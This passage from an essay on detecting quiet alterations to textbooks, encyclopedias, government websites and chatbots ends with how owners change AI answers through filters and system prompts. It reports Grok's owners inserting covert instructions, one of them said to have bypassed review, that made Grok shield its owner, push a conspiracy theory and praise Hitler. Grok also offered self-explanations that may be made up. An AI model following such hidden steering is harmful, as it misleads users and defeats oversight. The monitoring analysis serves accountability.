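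Comparing the published editions would have missed the Unit 731 deletion, which showed only in Ienaga's draft. The earlier edition did not mention the unit, and the ministry blocked the footnote he tried to add to the next one, so the two editions matched on this point.

### India's "rationalised" textbooks

India's recent changes were much easier to find because the textbooks' publisher released a list of most of them. The National Council of Educational Research and Training (NCERT), which the central government set up, writes textbooks used by schools across the country. In 2022 it announced a long list of deletions, which it called rationalisation. It said it wanted to lighten pupils' workload after the pandemic by removing material that was repeated elsewhere, too difficult or no longer relevant.

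That June, the Indian Express, a national newspaper, checked the list against the existing history, politics and sociology textbooks. The cuts included an account of the 2002 riots in Gujarat, in which more than a thousand people died, most of them Muslims. Narendra Modi, now prime minister, headed the state government at the time. The council also dropped a chapter on the courts of the Mughals, the Muslim dynasty that once ruled much of India, and shortened passages on caste discrimination and protest movements.

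After the reprinted books reached schools in 2023, the newspaper compared them with the old ones and found further cuts that were not on the list. Two passages were missing from the politics textbook for the final school year. One had explained that Gandhi's efforts to unite Hindus and Muslims provoked Hindu extremists into trying to kill him. The other had mentioned that the government briefly banned the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which Modi's party grew, after Gandhi's assassination. The council's director, Dinesh Prasad Saklani, said that leaving the passages off the list was possibly an oversight, but the council did not restore them.

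Another newspaper, The Hindu, found a smaller unannounced change the same month. A sentence in a politics textbook had named the leaders who usually chaired the committees that drafted India's constitution. The new edition removed only Maulana Azad, a Muslim who became the country's first education minister.

The workload explanation is partly convincing. The council also removed the periodic table from the science textbook for 15-year-olds, which helped no political party. It shortened the section on the Emergency of 1975–77, when a government led by the Congress party, Modi's main rivals, jailed its opponents. Modi's party likes to remind voters of that period, so this cut went against its interest. But deleting one man's name from a sentence or a few lines about Gandhi's killers saves pupils no work, and these small cuts all favor the same political side. The unannounced changes are therefore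 much better evidence of revisionist drift than the long official list, which mixes political cuts with ordinary trimming.

The scholars Suhas Palshikar and Yogendra Yadav, who had been chief advisers for the politics textbooks, said in 2023 that they could see no educational reason for the cuts. They asked the council to take their names off the books.

The council's explanation later changed. In 2024 a new edition of the final-year politics textbook referred to the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya that Hindu activists demolished in 1992, only as a "three-domed structure". Saklani now argued that schools should not teach children about riots, because the aim was to raise positive citizens and not violent or depressed ones. This argument about what pupils should know would apply equally to the Gujarat deletion, so workload seems less likely to have been the only reason for that earlier cut.

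In a new set of textbooks in 2025, the book for 12-year-olds no longer covered the history of the Mughals, and several reports treated this as another deletion. The council had moved the topic to the next grade's book, which came out a few months later and dwells more on the Mughals' violence than the old textbooks did. Someone who compared only the old and new books for 12-year-olds would have wrongly concluded that the topic had been deleted, and would have missed the change in tone.

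### American textbooks in different states

In the United States, publishers can sell several versions of a textbook at once, because states set their own standards for what pupils should learn and publishers adapt their books to the largest markets. In *Two States. Eight Textbooks. Two American Stories* (2020), Dana Goldstein of The New York Times compared eight American history textbooks used in California, where Democrats dominate, and Texas, where Republicans do. The books from the two states had the same publishers and often credited the same authors.

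She found hundreds of differences. The publisher McGraw-Hill printed the Bill of Rights with notes. In the California edition, a note on the right to bear arms explained that courts have allowed some regulation of guns. The Texas edition had a blank space there. California's books also covered in more detail how discrimination kept Black families out of the new suburbs after the Second World War.

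The publishers said they follow each state's standards and its reviewers' comments. This explanation fits much of the pattern. California, for example, requires schools by law to teach the contributions of gay and transgender Americans, and its textbooks cover them in more detail. But the explanation only shifts the question from the publishers to the politicians and officials who write the standards, since they can change a textbook's content without writing any of it themselves.

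Goldstein chose her examples by reading, so they cannot show how common such differences are. *Content Analysis of Textbooks via Natural Language Processing* (Lucy, Demszky, Bromley and Jurafsky, 2020) used software to count how often 15 history textbooks widely used in Texas named particular people and groups, and to examine the verbs and descriptions attached to them. Nearly all of the most frequently mentioned individuals were white men, and Latino people hardly appeared. The verbs used for Black people tended to portray them as having little power or control over events.

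The study also matched the books to the places that bought them, and found that more conservative counties tended to buy textbooks that gave less space to women and Black people. This correlation could arise without anyone altering the text, if districts chose different titles from the same catalogue.

Revisionist drift is by definition a change over time, so neither comparison detects it. The blank space in the Texas edition might be a deletion, or the note might have been written for California and never offered to Texas. Someone would need the earlier Texas edition of the same book to tell which.

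## What changes when an encyclopedia is online or written by AI?

Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of its articles, and anyone can open them in a few seconds, whereas textbook readers have to track down an old edition.

### Wikipedia's revision history

When an editor saves a change, Wikipedia's software, MediaWiki, keeps the old text and stores the new text as a separate revision, with its own number, the time, the editor's account name and the number of the previous revision. A reader can compare any two revisions side by side from the article's history page. The software does the comparing that the editors of Stalin's *Short Course* did mostly by hand. Undoing an edit creates another revision, so a deletion and its reversal both stay in the record.

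Wikipedia's administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can delete an article or hide a revision from the public, for example to protect someone's privacy. But the Wikimedia Foundation offers the whole encyclopedia, including its history, as a free download. Anyone who kept last year's download has a copy that nobody at Wikipedia can change.

Altering most articles takes only a web browser and a minute or two, and tracing the alteration is nearly as easy.

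### WikiScanner

In 2007 Virgil Griffith, a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology, traced Wikipedia edits to find out whether companies were changing their own entries, as he had read congressional offices were. When someone edited without logging in, Wikipedia at the time showed their IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. *See Who's Editing Wikipedia* (Borland, 2007) describes how Griffith downloaded the encyclopedia, extracted 34.4 million of these edits and looked up who held each address. He put the results online as a searchable database called WikiScanner.

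In November 2005, someone using an IP address belonging to Diebold, which made voting machines, deleted 15 paragraphs from the article on the company. The paragraphs covered security experts' doubts about the machines and the chief executive's fundraising for President Bush. Another editor soon restored them. A user at Wal-Mart made a subtler change, replacing a statement that the company paid less than other shops with one that it paid nearly double the minimum wage. This edit sanitized the article without necessarily making it false. The office of Senator Conrad Burns apparently changed the heading "A controversial voice" to "A voice for farmers".

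Most of the edits were harmless, though. One from the CIA's network concerned song lyrics in an episode of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. An address identifies a network, not a person, so a visitor or an intruder could have made some of the changes. The search also missed anyone who logged in under an invented name. Borland noticed that many of the most self-serving edits dated from before 2006, when the congressional edits made the news. WikiScanner could not show whether companies stopped after that or learned to use accounts.

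### Croatian Wikipedia

Diebold was never an owner of Wikipedia in the sense used here, because it could delete paragraphs but could not stop others from restoring them. In the Croatian edition, a group of administrators did have that power.

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and each chooses its own administrators and largely makes its own rules. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that a small group took over the Croatian edition between about 2011 and 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. Its main example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp, but from 2017 to 2020 the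 Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". The Croatian article also gave low death tolls from known deniers the same weight as historians' work.

*Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in the Wikipedia editors' newspaper, reports that editors had been complaining since about 2007 and newspapers since 2010. Yet the leading administrator kept his position until November 2020, when volunteers from across Wikipedia's projects voted to ban him. In June 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment by an anonymous outside expert. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* credits the ban to the Foundation's investigation, but the expert started work three months after the ban.

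The public log was of limited help because it only showed what had happened to the text. The administrators reversed edits that restored deleted passages and blocked the people who made them. New administrators could have outvoted the group, but only a "bureaucrat" can appoint them, and for a time the group's leader was practically the only active bureaucrat. The edition also had two "checkusers", who can see private technical data and are supposed to catch people using several accounts. Both were friends of the group, and a Wikipedia official told Kharazian and colleagues that one of them eventually fabricated data to clear himself. The assessment described the group's members as "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". They coordinated in private chats on Discord and Telegram, which the log did not cover.

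Critics appealed to the wider Wikipedia community at least three times, through public discussions called requests for comment. These could not settle the matter, which the assessment called a significant weakness in how the Foundation and its volunteers govern the projects. The Foundation rarely intervenes in a local edition. Its head of trust and safety told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood the risks of having separate editions for such similar languages.

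Those editions date from 2003, when Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedias split from a shared Serbo-Croatian one. The assessment argued that the split let people sort themselves by political outlook, which left each edition with too few editors who disagreed. Kharazian and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, because the Serbian edition had the same origin and a similar readership but wasn't captured. They interviewed 15 people and concluded that Serbian Wikipedia was harder to capture because it had shared power early. Anyone who stayed for a month could become an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat. This is plausible, but the description of these rules comes from one of the Serbian edition's founders, recalling events almost twenty years later, and a comparison of two editions can't rule out other causes.

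### Ruwiki

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy and change its articles, so a government that cannot control Wikipedia can encourage a replacement. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of the Russian branch of the Wikimedia movement, launched one called Ruwiki in June 2023. It began as a copy of Russian Wikipedia, and Ruwiki's staff then edited the copied articles to comply with Russian law.

Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, identified what Ruwiki had changed in the articles it copied from Wikipedia. Both sites run on MediaWiki, and the copied articles kept their Wikipedia revision numbers, so the researchers could search Wikipedia's history for the latest Ruwiki revision of each article. If they found it, Ruwiki had copied the article without changing it. If not, they went back through Ruwiki's history to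 the last revision that both sites shared and compared it with Ruwiki's latest revision. This excluded the changes Wikipedia's editors had made since the copying, which a comparison of the two current articles would have included.

By September 2023, Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 of 1,925,452 articles, or 1.75%. Just over half had changes to the text itself, and the rest only to things like references, tags and formatting. Another 0.92% of the total were missing or inaccessible. The changed articles accounted for 14.2% of page views on Russian Wikipedia, about eight times their share of articles. This is partly because the editors concentrated on the war in Ukraine, which many people were reading about. They had changed 77.5% of the articles linked to both Russia and Ukraine.

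The researchers then had a language model summarise the changes in each article and sort the summaries into groups. The table covers the 30,599 articles they could classify this way.

| Kind of change | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Places moved from Ukraine to Russia or to the "people's republics" it backed | 24.2% |
| Page templates and other background data | 18.2% |
| Labels on cultural topics, including age warnings | 11.8% |
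| Terms for the war | 11.2% |
| Notices advising caution in editing, removed | 10.4% |
| Sanctions on Russian people and companies | 8.2% |
| Legal labels on medicines | 5.3% |
| LGBT rights and history | 0.5% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The first, fourth and sixth rows, about 44% of the total, contain most of the political changes. Editors replaced "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic" and removed words such as "invasion" and "war". They also tended to delete references to Ukrainian government websites and add references to Russian ones. The percentages are rough, because the same language model that sorted the changes also checked the sorting. The count of changed articles is much more reliable, since it depends only on matching revision numbers, but it leaves out new articles written for Ruwiki and covers only the site's first few months.

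Trokhymovych and colleagues also found that 53% of Ruwiki edits were made on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia, and that Ruwiki had little activity at weekends. That looks like paid work, although Russian Wikipedia's volunteers may live in more time zones, which would also spread out their edits.

Copying the encyclopedia may have been easier than manipulating the original. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), which draws on interviews with editors, found no clear evidence of a Russian operation on English Wikipedia's articles about the war in 2022 and 2023. Editors had restricted who could change those articles, and they rejected Russian state media as a source. The Russian government also may not have tried to manipulate the articles.

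### Grokipedia and the case against Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. xAI's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles, and readers can only suggest corrections. A change to the model or its instructions could therefore affect many articles without a person editing any of them.

Musk justified the project by arguing that Wikipedia is biased. He called it an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised that his version would tell the whole truth. Wilmot (2026) reports in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* that Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger and some Republican lawmakers also accuse the site of a left-wing, "academic" bias.

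*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It used language models to rate how favourably each encyclopedia portrays politicians. Wikipedia's portrayals were slightly more positive for politicians with liberal views on LGBT rights and immigration. But Grokipedia was more favourable to the economic right, and politicians' ideology explained 22% of the variation in its portrayals, a much larger share than on Wikipedia. The ratings may reflect the models' own leanings, and they can't show which portrayals are deserved. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite an earlier study by Greenstein and Zhu that found Wikipedia no more biased than articles in an expert-written encyclopedia. However, critics of an "academic" bias might expect experts to share it.

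Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's other co-founder, made a similar complaint in November 2025 about the article "Gaza genocide". He called it one of the worst he had seen in a long time because it stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. He wanted it to say that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had either made or rejected that charge. Editors who had spent a long time weighing the evidence objected, and one told him that he was "just an editor". Whichever side was right, the argument is on a public page, and even a co-founder could not simply overrule the other editors.

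Much of Grokipedia came from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis copied nearly the whole site within three days of its launch and found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also had copied text, including one on an Indian power station that reproduced the grammatical mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia Foundation, but the two researchers published their data so that others could check it.

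Grokipedia does not use MediaWiki, so the researchers could not follow individual edits as the Ruwiki study had. Instead they split each article into short passages, converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close the lists were to those from Wikipedia. Articles with the notice scored 0.90 on average and the others 0.77, where 1 means identical. Articles on elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia than other articles did. The score measures similarity in meaning, not the percentage of words that match, and it is a poor way to find small changes, because replacing one word, as Stalin did with "faction", would hardly affect it.

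*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) describes later versions of Grokipedia as relying less directly on Wikipedia's text. By August 2026, the site had more than six million articles.

### The politicians' biographies

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether Grokipedia's slant has changed over time. It compared Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's in February 2026 and again on 8 November, five days after the midterm elections. The first comparison covered 1,162 Democrats and Republicans, and the second added 452, for a total of 1,614.

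A program that classifies political text scored every sentence twice, once for the probability that its author supports conservatives ($c$) and once for liberals ($l$). A biography's lean is the average difference over its $n$ sentences:

$$\text{lean}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-l_i).$$

The shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's, so it is positive if Grokipedia's version reads as more conservative. For instance, both encyclopedias report that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law in 2019 against most abortions, but Grokipedia opens the sentence by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". That description raised the estimated probability of a conservative author from almost zero to almost one.

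In February, 89% of Republicans' biographies had shifted to the right, by 0.126 on average. Democrats' biographies had shifted by an average of 0.001. In November, the averages for the same politicians were 0.125 and 0.000. Because they stayed stable even though Grokipedia had apparently rewritten many articles in March, this looks like a constant bias rather than drift, at least on average and since February. Individual biographies may still have changed in opposite directions. A February baseline also can't reveal changes during Grokipedia's first three months, but the copy that Triedman and Mantzarlis made in October 2025 could.

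Koch and Posztos argue that Grokipedia exaggerates ideology and does not favour a party. For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, they used a standard score, $x$, based on how each had voted, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The shift in November was roughly

$$0.067+0.227x.$$

This is zero at about $x=-0.3$. Politicians to the left of that point read as more liberal on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and those to the right of it read as more conservative. The stretching is uneven, because even a politician exactly in the centre reads as more conservative on Grokipedia.

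The study found no clear evidence that Musk's political allies got special treatment. The biographies of 27 Republicans whose races received at least $100,000 from Musk's campaign group had shifted by 0.172, against 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. Chance could easily produce that difference, but with so few people the test could have missed moderate favouritism. The classifier used for all these results also cannot distinguish a sentence that takes a politician's side from one that merely describes the politician's views. Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's and may just describe more of those views, although the pattern also held for the third of biographies closest to Wikipedia's in length.

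### The unannounced halt

In mid-2026, researchers DiResta and Robertson noticed that some suggested corrections to Grokipedia had been waiting for more than six weeks, though decisions had once taken minutes (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, 2026). They first suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. To test this, they submitted an uncontroversial update, that SpaceX had begun selling shares to the public in June. It joined the queue behind identical suggestions from other users.

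They then collected the public logs of 34,519 articles, with 225,496 suggested edits, and found no decisions after late April. About 13,000 suggestions were still waiting, and xAI had not announced a halt. The articles might still have been changing without log entries, so the researchers compared copies saved in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It had copies from before and after 24 April for about 480 of the articles, and the main text was the same in every pair.

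A more serious problem was that the logs' record of past decisions changed. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism had saved many of the logs between October 2025 and January 2026, and many edits listed as accepted in those copies now appeared as rejected. This had happened to nine of the ten launch-week edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, though the article seemed to include their content. The likely cause was a mass rewrite on 14 March. Each suggested edit pointed to a particular passage, and when the rewrite changed that passage, the software could no longer find it and marked the edit as rejected.

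This was probably an accident, and it is hard to see how it would have benefited Musk. But it means Grokipedia's log is not a reliable baseline, because the owner's software can rewrite past entries and only someone with an outside copy will notice. Wikipedia's history is more trustworthy largely because so many people can download it.

Grokipedia also reaches people who don't visit it, because AI systems cite it in their answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count of about 356,000 such citations, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

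The halt ended in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish news report, described Grok as checking articles and handling suggestions again, and Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, confirms that updates have resumed. Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in his own Grokipedia biography and none in his Wikipedia one, though he thought the Wikipedia biography lacked any criticism of his work. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Both Grokipedia articles carried the label "fact-checked by Grok".

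## What made detection possible in the past?

Nearly every alteration described so far came to light because someone compared the altered text with an earlier one. The main exceptions are changes the owner announced, such as the replacement of the Beria pages. Otherwise, detection required a surviving earlier text and someone with a reason to compare the two.

Changes in the *Siku quanshu* and India's unlisted cuts could be detected because the earlier text survived in older printings outside the owner's reach. When the owner altered a text before publication, only a draft or proof could show the original. Le Breton and Stalin kept these themselves, so outsiders saw Le Breton's only after a chance sale and Stalin's only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ienaga had his own draft, but the ministry's spoken objections went on record only because he sued.

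Someone who knew the original text can warn others that it was changed, even without a copy. Diderot saw that someone had cut his article, but he could not show readers what was missing. Memory like his gives people a reason to search for the missing text, but it is lost when the person dies.

Sometimes a copy of the old version survives by accident. *NewsDiffs* (Price and Sullivan, 2013) describes a New York Times report that opened by saying police had arrested dozens of Occupy Wall Street demonstrators after allowing them onto a bridge. The Times then rewrote the opening to leave out the permission. Price and Sullivan suppose that the old wording survived because someone had left the page open in a browser tab. The reporter replied that the body of the article had stayed consistent, a claim that is hard to check without the old version.

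| Case | What exposed the change | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Encyclopédie* | Diderot's memory, then a volume of proofs | Up to 2 years for Diderot, about 170 for the proofs |
| *Siku quanshu* | Older printings and the censors' working copy | Over a century until the working copy appeared in print |
| *Short Course* | Drafts in state and party archives | About 70 years |
| Ienaga's note on Unit 731 | His draft and a lawsuit | 14 years until the final ruling |
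| Diebold's edit to Wikipedia | Public edit log, searched with WikiScanner | About 2 years until Griffith traced it |
| India's unlisted textbook cuts | A newspaper's comparison with the old books | Less than a year |
| Grokipedia's changed edit log | Copies saved by a journalism centre | A few months |

Detection did not always lead to a remedy. Editors of Croatian Wikipedia could see what its administrators were doing, but removing the leading one still took about a decade.

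### The alterations nobody found

The table can include only alterations that somebody eventually found, so its apparent evidence that owners get caught, and sooner than they used to, is unreliable. This problem is called survivorship bias. If a hundred printers had censored their authors as Le Breton did and ninety-nine had burned the proofs, historians would know only of the one whose proofs survived.

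The delays have the same problem. An alteration from 2005 cannot have stayed hidden for 170 years, so every recent case in the table has a short delay. Other alterations of the same age may still be hidden, and they will lengthen the average only if someone finds them. The record probably also overrepresents owners who kept their papers, and deleted paragraphs relative to single changed words.

More historical cases would not solve this, since they would all have been selected in the same way. A better method is to choose a set of pages in advance and check every one, whether or not anyone suspects a change. The checker then knows how many pages stayed the same as well as how many changed.

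### How many pages to check

Suppose an owner has altered a share $p$ of the pages in a reference work, and a checker compares $n$ randomly chosen pages with an unaltered copy. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered page is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The surviving proofs cover about 3% of the *Encyclopédie*'s last volumes. If 3% of pages are altered, the checker needs 99 pages for a 95% chance of including an altered one, because the chance that none of the 99 is altered is $0.97^{99}$, or about 0.049.

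A checker who can guess which subjects the owner cares about needs to read far fewer pages. If the owner has altered 30% of the pages on sensitive subjects (an assumed figure), nine pages chosen at random from those subjects give at least a 95% chance of including an altered one, since $0.7^9$ is about 0.040. On Ruwiki, the measured share of altered articles was 1.75% among all copied articles and 77.5% among those linked to both Russia and Ukraine. A checker would need 170 articles for the same chance when sampling from all copied articles, but only three when sampling from those linked to both countries.

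If all 99 pages match, the owner is unlikely to have altered more than about 3% of the pages, but in a work of 9,000 pages that could still be about 270 pages. The calculation assumes that the checker notices every alteration in the sample. Someone skimming for missing paragraphs would overlook Le Breton's removal of the word "dull". A checker who spots only half of the altered pages needs to check 199 pages instead of 99.

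Given the arithmetic, someone monitoring a chatbot should ask mostly about subjects where the owner has something to gain or lose, such as its own lawsuits or a government it depends on for a licence. But some questions should be drawn at random, because nobody can foresee all of an owner's interests. Few people checking Le Breton's work would have thought to look up the verb "to vomit". Questions on neutral subjects also show how much the answers change for ordinary reasons, as the neutral names did in De Weerdt's word counts. A targeted sample, however, cannot show how much of the whole system has changed.

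All of this requires an unaltered copy for comparison. If nobody saved the chatbot's earlier answers, we can only learn how it answers now, no matter how many questions we ask it.

### Government web pages

Software can save and compare thousands of web pages on a schedule, so a baseline exists before anyone suspects a change. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a North American network of academics, staff and volunteers, has tracked US government websites since 2016. *Climate of Suppression* (Pacenza, Gehrke and colleagues, 2025) describes how EDGI followed 4,429 pages from the day President Trump returned to office in January 2025.

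EDGI or the Internet Archive, the nonprofit library that runs the Wayback Machine, saved each page every other weekday. A program compared the newest copy with an earlier one and flagged the differences, and EDGI's reviewers decided which were important. They ignored corrected typos, routine news updates and code changes that visitors cannot see. According to EDGI's *Federal Environmental Web Tracker About Page*, each entry in its public database links to copies from before and after the change, so readers can check the reviewers' judgement.

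In six months the reviewers recorded 879 important changes on 639 pages, or 14% of the pages they were watching. We rarely have a rate like this for the historical cases, because hardly anyone counted the texts that stayed the same. EDGI chose its pages based partly on what the first Trump administration had altered and partly on Project 2025, a conservative plan for the second, so the 14% is not the rate for government websites in general.

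The comparison with 2017 shows how much that choice may matter. Michigan Public's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025) reports that EDGI found 632 important changes in the first 100 days of 2025, against 371 in the same period of 2017, when it was watching more than 25,000 pages. It watched far fewer pages in 2025, so it found roughly ten times as many changes per page. The government clearly altered more pages in 2025, since the total rose despite the shorter list. But some of the tenfold difference probably comes from EDGI choosing better pages to watch, and the figures don't show how much.

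The comparisons revealed small wording changes as well as deletions. On a page for water utilities, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced "climate change" with "near- and longer-term weather variability". The federal disaster agency renamed its "Climate Resilience" page "Future Conditions". On several EPA pages, the heading "Environmental Justice and Equity" became "Population Impacts", but the paragraphs under it stayed the same. Like Stalin's replacement of "faction", these edits would not look odd to a reader who had only the new version.

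Detecting the changes to the EPA's main climate site took more than one check. Pacenza and colleagues found the site almost unaltered in August 2025. *EPA erases references to human-caused climate change from websites* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that by December the agency had deleted information about greenhouse gases from human activity, and that the site's section on the causes of warming listed only natural ones, such as changes in the Earth's orbit. In Eco-Business' *What one year of Trump’s climate censorship reveals*, Izzy Pacenza of EDGI says that the EPA removed about 80 pages and made "very targeted" deletions on some that stayed online.

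Frequently saved copies of a web page can closely date a change to it. EDGI's *EPA's Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark* (2026) compares a copy of the research site from 8 September 2026 with one from 10 September, when it was gone. EDGI's *EPA Removes Study on Impacts of Hydraulic Fracturing From Website* (2026) uses the same method to date the removal of a study of fracking and drinking water to 9 September. The articles came out nearly four and nearly eight weeks after the removals, so most of the delay was in reviewing and writing. The copies in EDGI's *EPA Removes Information about Agency and Environmental History*, however, are from May and November 2025, so by themselves they only place the change within a six-month window.

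Finding a deletion quickly can also make it possible to reverse the deletion. The Department of Agriculture deleted many climate pages in January 2025. Farmers and environmental groups sued, and the department began restoring the pages in May.

EDGI's main weakness is that it can only catch changes on pages it has chosen to watch. In the summer of 2026, the Department of Energy deleted more than 1,600 pages of advice on saving energy (Yoder, 2026, *Why did energy-saving tips disappear from the Energy Department website?*). EDGI's 2025 list included only 180 of the department's pages, so unless the list had since grown enormously, most of the deleted pages were not on it. Journalists noticed the deletion within weeks because it was so large, but a changed sentence on one of those pages could easily have gone unnoticed.

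The total of 879 also includes changes that are not revisionist drift, because EDGI records any substantial change in content, emphasis or links, whoever benefits. For example, in March 2025 a NOAA climate site gained a passage on the agency's legal duty to inform the public about climate change, which did not suit the administration. A new government may also have good reason to take down a page about a programme it has ended. Deleting human causes from a page on why the planet is warming is much harder to defend, because no new evidence had cast doubt on them. EDGI campaigns against many of the changes it records, so its judgement of which changes are important deserves more caution than the saved copies do.

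Those copies are useful only while someone other than the agency holds them. The EPA has its own web archive, with material going back at least 20 years, and plans to close it at the end of 2026, according to *The EPA is quietly killing its web archive* (Santarsiero, 2026). EDGI's co-founder Gretchen Gehrke told Santarsiero that the information would be "lost forever". That may be too pessimistic, since the Wayback Machine has copied the archive many times over the past ten years, according to *EPA quietly “decommissioning” its web archive* (Jacobs, 2026). The motive may not be political, since the Biden administration tried to close the same archive in 2022 because of its cost, and put the plan off after historians, librarians and environmentalists protested. Anyone who wants to know whether the outside copies are complete has to compare them with the original before it goes offline.

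### News articles

News sites change their text far more often than reference works do, mostly for innocent reasons. A reporter posts a rushed story, and editors and other reporters rework it through the day. In 2011 the New York Times' executive editor, Jill Abramson, said it was unrealistic to keep a permanent record of everything the paper had done. The following year a team of three built NewsDiffs in little more than a weekend. This outside tool saved successive versions of articles from the Times, CNN, the BBC and Politico, and let readers compare any two versions of a story.

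By March 2013 NewsDiffs was following 62,000 articles, 28,000 of them from the Times. Price, one of its makers, and Sullivan, then the Times' public editor, reported that 44% of articles had changed at least once and 15% at least three times, but only 9% had an official correction, so at least a third had changed without one. That figure overstates how often mistakes were removed without notice, because it also includes changes made to improve phrasing or add later news.

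NewsDiffs worked well when someone already had a reason to look. After the Times wrongly reported that Hillary Clinton was the target of an investigation, the versions saved by NewsDiffs showed that the paper had changed this claim after two hours. The paper added a correction more than 12 hours after the story first appeared, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Without the saved versions, readers would have had only the paper's own account of what changed and when.

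The makers of NewsDiffs also wanted it to uncover changes that nobody knew about, but they said it did not yet do this well. It had no way to pick out a softened accusation from thousands of routine edits. EDGI keeps the reviewing manageable by watching a short list of pages, whereas NewsDiffs saved nearly everything its sources published and had nobody to read it. CJR reported that Price hoped to build a filter for meaningful changes, but NewsDiffs was a spare-time project on MIT's servers, and he was busy looking for a job.

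## How can an owner change what an AI system says?

An owner can change a chatbot's answers in at least five ways. From quickest to slowest, the owner can change an output filter, the system prompt, the documents the system retrieves, the post-training, or the choice of training data. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, compare all of these except retrieval. They find that changing filters and prompts is cheap but has superficial effects, while changing training costs far more and has a deeper effect on what the model has learned. A chatbot has no single public text, so its versions can't be saved the way NewsDiffs saved each version of a news article.

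### Output filters

An owner can add a name to a filter's word list and almost immediately block replies that contain it. A filter that uses a trained model takes longer to build, but it can recognise a subject however the reply is worded. Both kinds of filter are better at hiding a subject than at softening an account of it.

Users can sometimes see a filter work, because it acts after the model has started writing. Ball and Hackemann cite Financial Times journalists who saw Yi-large, a Chinese model, produce an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Unless someone records the screen, the original answer is lost within seconds. Pan and Xu (2026) report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* cases in which the service shut down and deleted the whole conversation, which also destroys the user's record.

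China's internet regulator has publicly described some filter changes. In its report on an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, which Pan and Xu quote, the regulator said that 360 and another company had made their systems more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. Comparing a model's old and new weights would not reveal a change like this.

### System prompts and Grok

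The best-documented changes to a system prompt involve Grok, the xAI model behind Grokipedia, which also answers users on the social network X.

In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's public system prompt instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. Whoever ordered the change, it comes closest of the Grok incidents to revisionist drift, because it shielded the owner from a damaging answer and no new evidence justified it.

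Removing the line did not bring the old answers back. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok, when tested that April, no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other hidden control. A routine model update or different search results could also explain the change, and outsiders could not check which explanation was right.

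Someone changed the prompt again in the early hours of 14 May. Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory Musk had repeatedly promoted, in replies about a dog picture and a baseball player's performance. A New York Times reporter documented the replies the same day. X then appears to have deleted many of them, which made the reporters' screenshots more valuable.

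xAI called this an unauthorised modification too. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to monitor the answers around the clock and to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review. A review process already existed, but whoever made the change had got round it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In some replies, Grok attributed its behaviour to an instruction to treat the genocide as real. This is weak evidence, because a language model can make up an explanation of its own behaviour.

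In early July, after Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI instructed it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, adds that the new prompt told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if it could substantiate them. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

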